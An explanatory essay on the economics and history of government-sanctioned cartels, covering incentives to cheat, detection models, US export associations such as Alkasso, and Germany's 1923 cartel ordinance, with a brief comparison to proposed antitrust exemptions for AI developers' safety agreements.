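# State-sanctioned cartels and what government monitoring did to compliance

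## Why agreements among rivals break down and what a government can change

A cartel is an agreement among competing firms to limit prices, output, capacity or territory. Cement makers may agree on a minimum price, steelmakers may each accept a quota (the share or amount of output allotted to each member), and shipping lines may divide routes among themselves. When all the members sell less, the price rises, and together they can earn as much as a monopolist would. Customers pay more, and the United States and the European Union now prohibit nearly all such agreements.

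For much of the twentieth century, governments in many countries permitted cartels, registered them, supervised them, and sometimes ordered firms to join. *Regulating Competition* (Fellman and Shanahan, 2016) traces these registers in countries as different as Norway, the Netherlands, Australia, Japan and India. The question of what such official backing achieves came up again in 2026, when AI developers and some members of Congress proposed exempting safety agreements among developers from US antitrust law. A company that promises its rivals to hold back can gain by secretly breaking its promise while they keep theirs, and the older cartels had to solve the same problem.

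### Why each member gains by cheating

A cartel becomes harder to hold together when it succeeds in raising the price. Once the price is well above the cost of making one more ton, a member makes a good profit on every extra ton it sells in secret, while all the members share the resulting fall in price. Every member can see this. The economist George Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, treated it as an axiom of human behaviour that "all agreements whose violation would be profitable to the violator must be enforced".

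In a cartel without outside help, only the prospect of losing later profits deters members from cheating. Suppose a firm earns 10 a period while every member complies, and 15 a period while it cheats unnoticed. Once the others find out, the agreement collapses for good and the firm earns 6 in every later period. Whether cheating pays depends on how much the firm cares about those later periods. Economists measure this with the discount factor, δ, which is the value today of a dollar received one period from now. A firm with a δ of 0.9 values the next period's dollar at 90 cents.

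A firm that complies forever earns 10 + 10δ + 10δ² + …, or 10/(1 − δ). If a firm cheats and its rivals notice at the end of the same period, it earns 15 once and 6 in every later period, or 15 + 6δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sums by (1 − δ) shows that compliance pays when 10 ≥ 15 − 9δ, so δ must be at least 5/9, about 0.56. If the rivals notice only after two periods, the cheating firm earns 15 twice. Compliance then pays when 10 ≥ 15 − 9δ², so δ must be at least the square root of 5/9, about 0.75.

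Compliance is worth 28.6 to a firm with a discount factor δ of 0.65. Cheating is worth 26.1 if the other firms learn of it after one period and 32.0 if they learn of it after two. The firm therefore keeps the agreement when reporting is quick and breaks it when reporting is slow, even though its costs and market are the same in both cases.

The general rule behind the example comes from a standard model in Overgaard and Møllgaard's *Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly* (2005). T is the one-period gain from cheating (here 15 − 10 = 5), and D is the later loss per period (here 10 − 6 = 4). With prompt detection, the threshold is T/(T + D). Each further period of delay raises the threshold to a higher root of that fraction, so a third period would raise it to 0.82 in the example. Uncertain detection also raises the threshold. If cheating comes to light only with probability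 p, the threshold is T/(T + pD), which is 0.71 when rivals catch half of all cheating and 0.93 when they catch a tenth of it.

In this model, if a period is a year, a firm that borrows at 10 percent has a δ of about 0.91, and with these payoffs it would comply even if its rivals needed six years to notice it cheating. Real members often have less reason to comply. Levenstein and Suslow (2006) point out in *What Determines Cartel Success?* that in an industry with many firms, each member's share of the joint profit is small, while the profit from undercutting everyone else is as large as ever. A firm that may not exist next year also has little reason to care about next year's profits. In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, Levenstein and Suslow (2010) studied 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. Members on the verge of bankruptcy proved too impatient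 to keep to the agreement, whereas swings in market interest rates had no apparent effect on otherwise stable cartels. This is a problem for any government that permits cartels as a remedy for a slump, because that is when the most members are close to bankruptcy.

### Catching cheats and punishing them

Stigler treated the policing of a cartel as a problem of information. Because discounts can be secret, a firm that loses orders cannot tell at first whether a rival undercut it or a few customers left by chance. It has to infer cheating from the pattern of lost business. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this to a game of dice. A player who expects to lose 15 rounds out of 50 and loses 20 may only be unlucky, but a player who keeps losing at that rate for 1,000 rounds should conclude that the die is unfair. A cheating firm can likewise keep profiting until its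 rivals have seen enough lost business to be sure.

Secret discounts are also harder to hide when more customers receive them. Stigler calculated that if rivals have a 1 percent chance of discovering each discount, they have a 63 percent chance of discovering at least one among 100 customers, and will almost certainly discover one among 1,000. Members therefore tend to cheat with a few large buyers and keep to the agreed price with small ones. Stigler thought fixing every firm's market share was probably the most efficient remedy. If someone inspects output, and firms that exceed their quotas compensate those that fall short, a firm gains nothing by secretly cutting its price. He noted that legal cartels used this method widely. It is risky for illegal cartels because prosecutors look for output records and payments between competitors.

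Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modeled a cartel whose members can see the market price but not each other's output. A low price may come from a member's overproduction or from weak demand. The firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all return for a fixed time to the larger output they would choose without an agreement, then resume the cartel. The fear of setting off such a price war keeps each member to its quota.

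In the model, price wars break out even though no one has cheated and every member can work this out. The firms have to fight them anyway, because letting a low price pass would make cheating profitable again. In a numerical illustration, with values close to estimates for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s, Green and Porter find about one price war a year, each lasting ten weeks. These wars deter cheating, but they are expensive and punish every member, because firms in this position cannot single out a suspect.

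A threat of strong retaliation may also not be credible, because a price war hurts the firms that wage it, as Taylor and Klein (2008) argue in *An Anatomy of a Cartel*. They cite studies of the bromine and sugar industries in the early twentieth century, where members answered cheating with small matching price cuts or a new round of negotiation.

The evidence on convicted cartels is consistent with this. About a third of the 81 cartels in Levenstein and Suslow's sample had a scheme for compensating members whose sales differed from their allotment, and these cartels were significantly less likely to break up. In the citric acid cartel of the 1990s, a company that sold more than its quota in one year had to buy from a member that had sold less than its quota the following year. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to collapse. Retaliation may not have caused the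 collapses, since firms presumably retaliate most where relations are already bad, but the pattern suggests that it rarely saves a cartel.

The role of cheating can be overstated, though. In their earlier survey, Levenstein and Suslow found that cheating ended only three of fifty cartel episodes in nineteen industries. Entry by new competitors was the main cause in just over a third, and quarrels over the terms of the agreement ended about a quarter. Other samples, which mostly count cheating together with internal disagreement, put the combined share between a quarter and nearly three fifths. Levenstein and Suslow suspect that cheating ends few successful cartels because the members have invested so heavily in watching one another. But even a cartel with perfect information about its members can fall to an outsider, a firm in the same market that has not joined the agreement.

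### What a government can supply

A state can provide several things that private cartels lack or have to improvise, and a cartel may receive one without the others.

The first thing a government can change is whether a cartel is legal. Members of a lawful cartel can meet openly, write the agreement down, keep output records and pay each other compensation. They also escape antitrust enforcement. *Cartels and Collusion*, a review of the empirical research, finds that effective antitrust policy is the most important determinant of cartel breakup. But a legal agreement is not necessarily enforceable. Levenstein and Suslow describe how, before the Second World War, members of many international cartels assumed that their contracts were legal but unenforceable. They could talk freely and set penalties, but they could not turn to a third party when someone broke the agreement.

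Where courts enforce cartel contracts like any other contract, members can sue a firm that exceeds its quota without having to start a price war.

A cartel register is an official list on which firms must enter their agreements. Some registers were open to the public, so that customers and possible competitors could learn what firms had arranged. Others, such as Australia's, were open only to the authorities. An entry shows what the firms promised but does not record what they went on to produce. Most registers also left out export cartels, banks, insurance companies and farm producers, as the historian Harm Schröter notes in the foreword to Fellman and Shanahan's book.

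If firms in the worked example must file output figures every month and an official compares them with factory records, a delay of two periods may shrink to one, which would lower the threshold from 0.75 to 0.56. This works only if the figures are true and reach somebody who is able and willing to act on them. Stigler was sceptical that reported prices would be true. He thought that even inspecting the sellers' accounts gave only limited assurance, and that there was ultimately no substitute for asking buyers what they had paid. Governments also sometimes help cartels unintentionally. Members of international cartels, for example, can follow each other's shipments in published trade and customs statistics (Evenett, Levenstein and Suslow 2001, *International Cartel Enforcement*).

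A government can deter cheating by making it unprofitable. In the example, a firm gains 5 from one period of cheating. A fine of 5 cancels this gain if every cheat is fined, even for a firm with no concern for the future, but if only one cheat in ten has to pay, the fine must be 50. Taylor and Klein's account of the American industry codes of the 1930s is based on the same comparison between the gain from cheating and the expected penalty. Unlike a price war, a fine falls only on the cheat, so loyal members lose nothing by it and have good reason to report violations. Whether firms believe the threat then depends on the officials and the courts.

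Governments can also control outsiders, through tariffs, licences, limits on new plants, or orders that bind firms that never signed the agreement. Private cartels have sought such help. American producers of ferrosilicon, an alloy used in steelmaking, fixed prices from 1989 to 1991 and asked for anti-dumping duties (extra tariffs on imports sold at unfairly low prices) against Brazil, China and other countries. Evenett and colleagues report that the United States imposed the duties in 1993 and 1994. The International Trade Commission reversed them after it learned of the price-fixing convictions.

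Governments can also supervise a cartel to protect its customers. Officials can examine prices, hear complaints from buyers, limit how long an agreement may run, or dissolve it. They may use the same output reports that members use to police each other, so this supervision is easily confused with enforcing the cartel. When a steel mill produces ten percent more than its quota, the other mills are alarmed, but customers welcome the extra steel. A ministry that acts against the mill for this is enforcing the cartel, and may not be checking whether the agreed price is too high.

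### Permitting, registering, approving and compelling

A cartel's legal status does not determine whether the government monitors its members or enforces their agreement. A government can require firms to form a cartel without ever inspecting their factories, or it can merely permit the cartel and still enforce every clause in court. Legal status does, however, affect what firms and officials are required to do.

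When a state permits an agreement, it does not punish the firms for making it. The firms do not have to tell anyone what they agreed to, and unless the courts help them, they must deal with cheating on their own.

Registration adds a duty to disclose. Officials learn that the agreement exists and can look into it later, but the parties do not necessarily need their consent to start. Norway kept a register from 1920 to 1993, but by Schröter's account its government hardly ever consulted it.

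Under an approval system, an authority has to judge each agreement on its merits, which requires evidence about the industry and enough staff to assess it. The authority can refuse the agreement, attach conditions or set an end date. The European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, set up procedures in the early 1960s to assess agreements that firms notified to it. In a chapter of Fellman and Shanahan's book, the historian Laurent Warlouzet shows that officials received more notifications than they could handle, which was one reason the policy ended in 2003.

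In a compulsory cartel, the law or an official order requires every firm in the industry to join. On paper, this leaves no outsiders, but it also brings in firms that would have refused their quotas if given the choice, perhaps because they had low costs and expected to grow. Such a firm may earn less in the cartel than it would in open competition. If so, the prospect of losing future cartel profits, which restrained the firm in the worked example, does not deter it from cheating, and only inspection and penalties can make it comply.

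## American export associations since 1918

The United States had prohibited most cartels since the Sherman Act of 1890, but in 1918 Congress made an exception for exporters with the Webb-Pomerene Act. The act allows American firms to form export associations, whose members may act together only in export trade. Congress had a 1916 report from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department. The commission described American exporters facing large foreign combines and recommended letting the exporters cooperate. The bill's sponsors spoke mostly of small producers who needed a common sales office. However, the act covers companies of any size, whether or not they face a powerful foreign buyer, as Atwood (1988) points out in *Conflicts of Jurisdiction in the Antitrust Field*.

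Representative Charles Carlin told Congress, "I have no sympathy with what a foreigner pays for our products." His worry was that export associations might raise prices at home. Senator Pomerene, one of the two main sponsors, said that Americans had not reached "that high plane of business morals" where they would extend the same privileges to foreigners as to themselves. The U.S. Supreme Court quoted both men in *United States v. Concentrated Phosphate Export Assn* (1968). It concluded that Congress had expected to increase exports by depriving foreigners of competition among American firms, without significantly hurting American consumers.

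### What an association may do and what it must file

The act, in the U.S. Code's *Promotion of Export Trade*, exempts an association and its export agreements from the Sherman Act if the association exists solely for export trade and does nothing else. An association loses this protection if it restrains trade within the United States or the export trade of an American competitor. It also may not do anything that "artificially or intentionally enhances or depresses prices within the United States" for the class of goods it exports. The act covers only goods, so firms cannot use it to sell services or license technology abroad.

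Within 30 days of its creation, an association must send the FTC a verified statement with its office addresses, the names and addresses of its officers and members, and a copy of its articles and bylaws. It must file a similar statement every 1 January. The commission may also demand information about its business, conduct and relations with other companies. An association that fails to file or answer loses the exemption and forfeits $100 for each day of delay.

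If the FTC suspects that an association is harming the home market or a rival American exporter, it summons the officers and investigates. It can then recommend changes, and if the association ignores them, the FTC refers the matter to the Attorney General.

The yearly statement contains no prices, tonnages or quotas. The FTC investigates to protect American customers and competing exporters. A member that secretly undercuts the association's price in Brazil breaks no rule in the act, so the FTC has no reason to pursue it.

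### The Silver Letter

For the act's first three decades, the FTC decided what it meant. Kirsh (1928) noted in *Foreign Trade Functions of Trade Associations* that after ten years no reported federal case had interpreted the act, and lawyers had to rely on departmental precedents and analogies.

The most important of these precedents was the Silver Letter, which the commission sent on 31 July 1924 to a committee of American silver producers who had asked what they were allowed to do. Until then, an association had to act as its members' selling agent abroad to qualify for the exemption. According to *The Causes and Consequences of Webb-Pomerene Associations* (Whitney 1993), the letter extended the exemption to associations that only allotted export orders among their members and fixed the prices at which each member sold. The commission also suggested in the letter that associations might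 lawfully make agreements with foreign producers, provided these affected only foreign markets.

### The alkali case

A court first ruled on the scope of the exemption 31 years after Congress created it. The Justice Department sued the United States Alkali Export Association (Alkasso) in 1944. The defendants argued that the FTC had to investigate first, but the Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1945. Judge Kaufman of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York decided the merits in *United States v. United States Alkali Export Ass'n* (1949). Alkasso's members made soda ash, used in glass, and caustic soda, used in soap, paper and rayon. The association had filed its papers with the FTC in 1919 and had grown from five members to eleven. Until 1941 it controlled well over 90 percent of American alkali exports.

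Alkasso had divided much of the world with its foreign rivals. In 1924 it agreed with the British company Brunner Mond, later part of Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), that the British would stay out of Cuba and supply 40 percent of the Mexican market. A 1929 agreement gave Alkasso 22.5 percent of the two countries' combined exports in 1930, rising to 25 percent by 1932. The Belgian company Solvay joined in 1936 and received Europe. ICI took the British Empire outside Canada and several Middle Eastern markets, and Alkasso received Canada, Mexico, Cuba and the Dutch East Indies, among others. ICI and Alkasso shared China, Japan and much of South America by quota. Levenstein and Suslow, in *International Cartels*, cite estimates that cartels of this kind controlled 30 to 40 percent of world trade in the 1930s.

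Alkasso told the FTC the broad outlines of these agreements, but it kept one term out of the documents. ICI's draft of the 1933 agreement had a clause limiting British shipments to the United States, which would have been illegal on its face. Alkasso's president, Finch, struck out that clause and a matching one about Europe and Australasia, then returned the draft. The head of ICI's New York subsidiary explained to London that this was "to avoid embarrassing questions" if the commission should ask for a copy, and that the deletions "will not alter the agreement". At the trial Finch denied that any such promise existed, but Judge Kaufman gave more weight to the letters. He also considered it significant that the final text divided up almost every country except the United States.

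Alkasso did its own policing, mostly aimed at outsiders. Under the international quotas, the association answered for all alkali that left the United States, whoever had sold it. If an independent dealer shipped 100 tons into another cartel member's territory, Alkasso had to deduct 100 tons from its own sales in the shared markets. Alkasso's members therefore wrote into their domestic contracts that the buyer could not export the goods, and they stopped supplying buyers who let alkali go abroad. Alkasso's foreign agents and ICI reported any unauthorised shipments that arrived, while inspectors at American docks examined outgoing cargoes. From these reports Alkasso compiled blacklists of "bootleggers" for its members. It also kept standing orders to buy any loose tonnage before an exporter could.

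Alkasso's members seem to have complied. Their contracts made it their exclusive export agent until 1940, when they dropped the clause because the FTC had objected to a similar one in another association, Pacific Forest Industries. Judge Kaufman found that they still refused export orders afterward, and that Alkasso still contacted members whose goods were being exported through other channels.

One likely reason for this loyalty is that Alkasso kept surplus caustic soda off the home market. Some caustic soda is a by-product of making chlorine, and as demand for chlorine grew, output of by-product caustic soda rose by some 270 percent between 1931 and 1941. At the start of each year Alkasso gave every member an export quota based on the member's share of domestic sales, but it let producers with a surplus exceed their quotas and cut the others back to make room. It also stored what it could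 not sell, normally 2,500 to 4,000 tons but at times more than 10,000. The quoted domestic price stayed almost constant from August 1937 to the end of 1944, although export prices fell sharply in the recession of 1937.

The United States exported only 7 to 10 percent of the caustic soda it produced. A member that violated the agreement abroad therefore put at risk the price of the other 90 percent or more, and stood to lose much more in the future than its export profits. An agreement that covered only exports would have given members less reason to comply.

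Judge Kaufman ruled against Alkasso on every point. He held that the exemption did not cover dividing world markets with foreign producers, even where this affected only foreign countries. Nor did it cover the campaign against independent exporters or the support of the domestic price. He considered the Silver Letter but did not follow it, because Congress had not entrusted the FTC with enforcing the Sherman Act. The companies had relied on the FTC's interpretation for much of their association's existence, but it did not protect them once the Justice Department sued. The case was civil, however, and Kaufman ordered only an injunction.

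A year later another federal court condemned the joint export efforts of the leading American makers of coated abrasives, including their jointly owned factories abroad. The companies argued that working together made their foreign business more profitable. Judge Wyzanski, whose opinion Atwood discusses, replied that the Sherman Act protected the flow of American exports and that the profits of a few stockholders were irrelevant.

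### The phosphate case

A 1968 case concerned what counts as an export. Five fertilizer producers, among them Mobil Oil and W. R. Grace, had sold phosphate to South Korea through their association in eleven transactions between 1961 and 1966. The American foreign aid program financed the sales, and most of the money never left the United States. The aid agency approved the goods and the quantity, regulated the bidding and paid the supplier. In two of the eleven transactions, the US government awarded the contract itself.

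The trial court thought the exemption applied because the fertilizer went to Korea. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, looking at the economics of the sales rather than at who had formally signed for the goods. American taxpayers paid the association's higher prices, and Congress had meant only foreigners to pay them. The majority also doubted that the producers needed help against foreign competition, since no other major trading nation could bid for these contracts. Two justices dissented. Justice White wrote that phosphate shipped from Florida to Korea is an export in the plain meaning of the word, and that Korea itself had asked for bids.

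The association had dissolved by then. In January 1967 the aid agency had barred export associations from certain contracts open only to American suppliers, and the members said this made joint selling uneconomical.

### What studies of the associations found

Associations never handled much of the country's trade. FTC staff studies put their share of American exports at 2 or 3 percent, according to Atwood, who blames the act's narrow terms and the lack of advance clearance. Exporters learned whether they had stayed within the exemption only after someone sued, and those who had guessed wrong faced treble damages (three times the proven harm) and conceivably prison.

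Many of the associations also did little. The economist Larson (1970) studied what made associations active. Whitney reports that Larson classified only six of a sample of 47 as active, and that activity was significantly more common in concentrated industries with uniform products. Cartel theory predicts this because a few sellers of an identical good can agree on one price and watch each other more easily than many sellers of different goods. Six active associations is a small number to draw conclusions from, though case studies suggest the same pattern. Amacher, Sweeney and Tollison (1978) studied the associations' effects, and Whitney calls the results of the two statistical studies mixed.

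Dick (1996), in *When Are Cartels Stable Contracts?*, asked why some associations lasted for decades while others soon broke up. The longer-lived ones tended to

- sell to small buyers,
- include most of their industry,
- operate when prices were stable and demand was growing, and
- have side agreements with foreign competitors.

Small buyers and stable prices both make secret discounts easier to detect, consistent with Stigler's theory. Wide coverage and foreign side agreements protect an association from outsiders. Alkasso had both, but Judge Kaufman ruled in 1949 that its foreign agreements were illegal. Associations with such agreements had tended to last longer, but exporters who obeyed the ruling had to give them up.

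Some associations were hardly cartels. Evenett and colleagues note that about 20 percent of those in Dick's study neither fixed prices nor divided markets. Their members cooperated only in promotion and marketing, so they had little to cheat on. Dick attributes an association's longevity partly to the value of its services to members. A firm that wants these services has a reason to stay regardless of the export price.

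### Certificates of review

By 1982, members of Congress worried that American firms were at a disadvantage abroad, especially against Japanese firms whose government encouraged them to cooperate. The Export Trading Company Act of October 8, 1982, offers exporters a certificate of review, which gives advance antitrust protection for conduct they specify. It also covers services. The act added an approval system to the existing system, under which associations were permitted but had to register.

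The applicant tells the Department of Commerce what it wants to do and gives information about its market. Within seven days Commerce must pass the application to the Attorney General, along with any information Commerce has on the applicant's market share. Within ten days Commerce must publish a notice that names the applicant and describes the conduct, so competitors and customers can learn of the plan before the government decides.

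The applicant must show that its conduct meets four standards. The conduct must not substantially lessen competition in the United States or substantially restrain a competitor's exports. It must not "unreasonably enhance, stabilize, or depress" domestic prices. It must not involve unfair methods against competing exporters, and it must not foreseeably lead to the exported goods being resold in the United States. Alkasso had argued that keeping a price steady is not the same as raising it, but the new standard covers both. However, it prohibits only unreasonable effects on domestic prices, a qualification that the 1918 act does not have.

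Commerce has 90 days to decide and needs the Attorney General's agreement to issue a certificate. Its economists and lawyers analyse the application, and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division does so separately. The certificate names its holder, lists the permitted conduct and may set conditions. Typical examples of such conduct on the International Trade Administration's *Export Trading Company* page include joint negotiation of freight rates and "Teaming up to avoid rivalries in export markets". A certificate can be very detailed. In 2025 Northwest Fruit Exporters applied to amend one that covers its members, 71 of them by the count in PolicyRisk's *Fruit Exporters Seek Updated Legal Shield for Overseas Sales*. One change would let a Washington State grower that was covered for apples add sweet cherries.

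While the certificate is in force, no one can prosecute or sue the holder under federal or state antitrust law for conduct the certificate lists, with two exceptions. The Attorney General can ask a court to stop conduct that threatens clear and irreparable harm to the national interest. Injured parties can sue if the conduct fails the four standards, but they can recover only their actual damages, with interest and legal costs, instead of the triple damages due in an ordinary antitrust case. The court presumes that certified conduct is lawful, and a plaintiff who fails to prove otherwise pays the holder's legal costs.

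Certificate holders must promptly report relevant changes and send Commerce an annual report that updates the application. If either department suspects that the conduct no longer meets the standards, Commerce asks the holder for information and can revoke the certificate if the holder refuses to answer. When a department finds a violation, Commerce sends the holder a notice with its reasons. It must then revoke or narrow the certificate between 30 and 90 days after the notice. A certificate obtained by fraud is void from the start.

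Few firms have wanted an export certificate. GAO's *Export Promotion* (1986), a review by the congressional auditors, counted 57 companies with certificates in October 1985. *Jurisdiction Over Export Conduct*, a casebook chapter from the 2000s, counted just over 100 certificate holders. In 2024 there were 69, and the International Trade Administration expected about nine applications a year, according to its *Supporting Statement*. One certificate can cover many firms, and the agency counts more than 2,000 companies covered since 1982, with exports of over $20 billion a year. Webb-Pomerene associations have become rare. The FTC listed seven in *Webb-Pomerene Act Filings* in May 2005, including exporters of cotton, dried fruit and soda ash.

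Exporters can also rely on a separate part of the 1982 law, which requires no paperwork and exempts export conduct from the Sherman Act unless it has a direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable effect on American commerce or on another American exporter. A firm confident that its conduct has no such effect has little to gain from applying for a certificate. There is no application fee, but the International Trade Administration's *Export Trading Company Act Guidelines* list time, money and the disclosure of confidential information among the burdens of applying. Alden Abbott, then a lawyer at the Justice Department, objected in 1982 that a law meant to remove regulatory obstacles had created new ones.

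In *Economic Impact of the U.S. Export Trading Company Act*, Levenstein and Suslow treat the program as the largest surviving policy of its kind. Many other countries had abolished their exemptions for joint exporting in the decade before they wrote.

### Whether filing helped members police one another

Filing alone seems to have done very little to stop members from cheating. This matters for the 2026 bill on safety agreements among AI developers, which also has a notice rule. In a Webb-Pomerene statement, an association tells the FTC who its members are, which the members already know. The Commerce Department estimates that the annual report on a certificate takes about two hours to complete. The department spends about $100,000 a year on the whole program, too little for many inspections. Officials use the information to judge whether an association is harming Americans, and neither law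 requires them to check whether a member has exceeded its quota.

Dick's results support the same conclusion. Every association in the study had the same filing duty, yet some lasted for decades and others did not, so filing cannot explain the difference. Filing might still have helped all of them last a little longer. Testing this would require comparing them with similar exporters who cooperated without filing.

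Legal status did help, though indirectly. When all members sell abroad through one office that sets the price and writes the invoice, none of them can offer a foreign customer a secret discount. A member can then cheat only by exporting outside the association, which shipping records and dock inspectors can help detect. Alkasso could run such an office and send inspectors to the docks for years at its own expense, which a secret cartel could hardly do. The alkali opinion contains no mention of a lawsuit by the association against a disloyal member, although cartels in some other countries, such as Austria and Finland, could take their contracts to court.

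The filing duty also gave Alkasso a reason to hide things. Its members reported what they believed to be lawful and left the most damaging promise out of the filed agreement. Government lawyers discovered the promise only when they obtained the companies' letters and internal minutes, more than a decade after it was made.

### The cost to foreign buyers

Even when an association obeys the law, its customers may pay more, and the law is designed so that those customers are abroad. A certificate holder has to show that it will not harm competition in the United States, but no official asks what will happen to customers in other countries. Neither the 1918 act nor the four standards of 1982 require exporters to face a single powerful buyer or a foreign cartel, as they sometimes do, although defenders can argue that joint selling only restores the balance in such cases. Atwood reads the 1982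 law as a decision to seek the best terms for American exports and not simply the largest volume, and he compares this philosophy to that of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel.

When Atwood wrote in 1988, virtually every country allowed its exporters to form cartels, so American buyers could end up paying higher prices to foreign cartels. The alkali case suggests that American export cartels can also harm American buyers, since Alkasso's control of exports helped keep the domestic price up.

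Foreign buyers have some recourse, because an American exemption does not bind foreign courts or competition authorities. When the European Economic Community brought a price-fixing case against a Webb-Pomerene association, the US government declined to protest and, in Atwood's account, virtually endorsed the case.

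## Germany's cartel ordinance of 1923 and the move to compulsory cartels

American export associations had to police their own members, since no official checked whether a firm kept to its quota. German cartels could sue members that broke the cartel agreement. From 1923 the German government also supervised cartels and gave their members a legal right to leave, but ten years later it was forcing firms to join.

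### Enforceable contracts and the first compulsory syndicates

A German statute of 1869 opened every trade to everyone, and companies that wanted to escape a cartel argued that cartel agreements violated this freedom. In 1897 the Reichsgericht, the highest civil court, rejected the argument in a case where a cartel of Saxon wood pulp producers had sued a member to hold it to their agreement. The judges reasoned that ruinously low prices harmed the public as well as the producers, and that the state itself raised some prices through tariffs. They would enforce a cartel contract unless the cartel sought a monopoly or exploited consumers. In Fellman and Shanahan's book, the historians Espen Storli and Andreas Nybø note that the courts then intervened against cartels only in exceptional circumstances.

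Cartels multiplied, though nobody knows by how much. Marburg (1964), in *Government and Business in Germany*, cites counts of 385 early in the century, 1,500 in 1923 and 3,000 in 1925, each made by a different body. The economist Hermann Levy distrusted such figures because a national total might include an agreement on room prices among a few Black Forest hotels.

In March and April 1919, new laws put producers in two industries, coal and potash, into compulsory cartels. Potash had a single syndicate for the whole country, while each coal district had its own selling company. The economics minister could order a firm to join, and regularly ordered a minority of coal firms to do so, according to Tschierschky's 1932 report for the League of Nations, *Review of the New Legislation Concerning Economic Agreements*.

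Compulsion did not settle the quarrels inside the coal industry. Kronstein and Leighton's *Cartel Control* (1946) reports that in 1931 the industry asked the government to release it from its cartel obligations, which would have let the stronger companies drive backward ones out of business. The government wanted to keep the Ruhr syndicate because it protected small mines from a sudden fall in prices. The syndicate then threatened to block its own renewal unless it got a wage cut, and the small mines urged the government to give in.

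### The ordinance of November 1923

By the autumn of 1923, Germany was in hyperinflation, and many people blamed the cartels for making it worse and for shifting the losses to consumers. On 2 November, Chancellor Gustav Stresemann's government used emergency powers to issue an ordinance against the abuse of economic power, so parliament never debated the text. In an official statement, the government promised to restore the freedom of the market and to oppose artificial limits on production.

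The ordinance allowed cartels but made their agreements void unless they were in writing. The minister could demand information about a cartel's activities and require it to submit its measures to him before they took effect. Unlike Norway, which opened its cartel register to the public, Germany did not publish the agreements. Firms could still cooperate without a written contract if they were willing to give up enforcement in court. Kronstein and Leighton believe that much of the real business of German cartels rested on word of mouth and custom.

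Under Article 4, the economics minister could act against an agreement that endangered the economy as a whole or the public welfare. Storli and Nybø write that the minister could order a cartel to disband. But Tschierschky, a cartel specialist of the time, writes that the minister could only apply to the new Cartel Court, which decided whether to annul the agreement or forbid a particular way of carrying it out.

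In either case the minister hardly used it. Kronstein and Leighton found eight dissolution cases between November 1923 and October 1926, all of which ended in compromise. One concerned sales terms that freed the sellers from liability if they failed to deliver. In the Depression years, the published reports contain no case in which the authorities dissolved a cartel under the ordinance or struck out a clause of an agreement.

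The minister claimed in 1928 to have handled four thousand cases since 1923, so he must have dealt with nearly all of them informally. Tschierschky thought close contact between the ministry and the cartels had produced good practical results. Kronstein and Leighton count the compromises as failures, but a cartel may settle by giving up the practice the minister objected to, so the number of settlements alone does not show who gave way.

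### The right to leave

Article 8 allowed a member to leave its cartel without notice for a weighty reason. An unreasonable restriction on the member's economic freedom counted as such a reason, especially if it concerned production, sales or prices. The firm was free to leave unless the cartel challenged the withdrawal in the Cartel Court within two weeks. The court's five members represented legal and economic interests, the general public and the two sides, and nobody could appeal its decisions. According to *German Cartel Regulation under the Decree of 1923* (1936), Article 8 became the most important part of the ordinance in practice.

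A right to leave can be more dangerous to a cartel than secret cheating. In the worked example in the first section, a cheat's profit eventually fell from 10 to 6 because the whole agreement collapsed. But if one firm leaves openly and the others still hold the price up, that firm can sell slightly below the cartel's price and perhaps earn 12 in every period. It is then better off outside the cartel, however much it values future profits.

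The Cartel Court soon limited the right to leave a cartel. In February 1924 it ruled that a general decline in business did not justify leaving, unless the cartel had caused the decline or the crisis had hit its members unequally. It added that firms which had profited from membership in good times should not use bad times as an excuse to quit. In May 1924 it refused to let a member leave over a price the member considered too high, because the member had not claimed that the price was unethically high.

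The court was more willing to release firms that complained about how the cartel treated them. It accepted excessive penalties, unreasonable dues and unequal treatment as weighty reasons for leaving. A member could also leave if the managers did not discipline all members equally. This gave managers a reason to pursue cheats, since a cartel that overlooked one member's discounts could lose the members who had kept to the agreed price.

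Kronstein and Leighton do not say how many members got out, but they report that suits often ended with the cartel buying off the unhappy member, which they call blackmail. *German Cartel Regulation under the Decree of 1923* reports the opposite complaint from supporters of cartels, who thought the court had made leaving far too easy and encouraged firms looking for an excuse to become price-cutting outsiders. Both complaints may be justified. A firm that wanted to lower its prices could not win by saying so, but it could search the cartel's conduct for a procedural fault and leave on that ground, or let the cartel pay it to stay.

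### Boycotts, deposits and private tribunals

Under Article 9, a cartel needed official permission before it could boycott a firm or cash the deposit a member had put up as security for good conduct. The decisions that Kronstein and Leighton discuss all concern boycotts. At first the Cartel Court was strict. In February 1927 it refused to let the Stahlwerksverband, the steel producers' cartel, boycott a company that would not join. The cartel argued that almost all iron merchants had accepted its rules, but the court replied that many had joined only because they feared retaliation.

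Large companies could also use the permission rule as leverage in negotiations. In 1931 a cartel tribunal ruled that the Dutch company Philips could not supply radio equipment to its own German subsidiary. Philips complained, and the Cartel Court held that the ruling amounted to a boycott and needed a licence. Within days the companies appear to have made a new cartel agreement that improved Philips's position.

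Most cheats never came before a public court. Cartels wrote arbitration clauses into their contracts, and their private tribunals fined members, awarded damages and expelled firms. Few members appealed, since a cartel could exclude those that resisted. Those that did appeal usually lost. In 1938 a Berlin court upheld an award against a member that had sold below the cartel price, although one of the arbitrators sat on the board of the company that managed the cartel. The same arbitrator had negotiated with the member about the disputed prices.

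When a cartel went directly to the civil courts, it could rely on the law of unfair competition as well as its contract. In February 1933 the Reichsgericht ruled against a member that had undercut the cartel price. The judges thought the low price might mislead the public into believing this firm was the most efficient.

These private sanctions were strong and had state backing, but they did not keep members loyal in the Depression. Schweitzer, in *Organisierter Kapitalismus und Parteidiktatur*, writes that many members sold below their cartels' list prices during the slump and returned to them only when rearmament was well under way. Kronstein and Leighton report that between April 1930 and July 1931 cartel prices fell by about 10 percent, while some prices in competitive markets fell by as much as 46 percent. They take this as proof that cartels had frozen the economy. But if the figures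 came from price lists, as a well-known index of cartel prices did, they leave out the secret discounts and exaggerate the difference.

### The price decrees of 1930 and 1931

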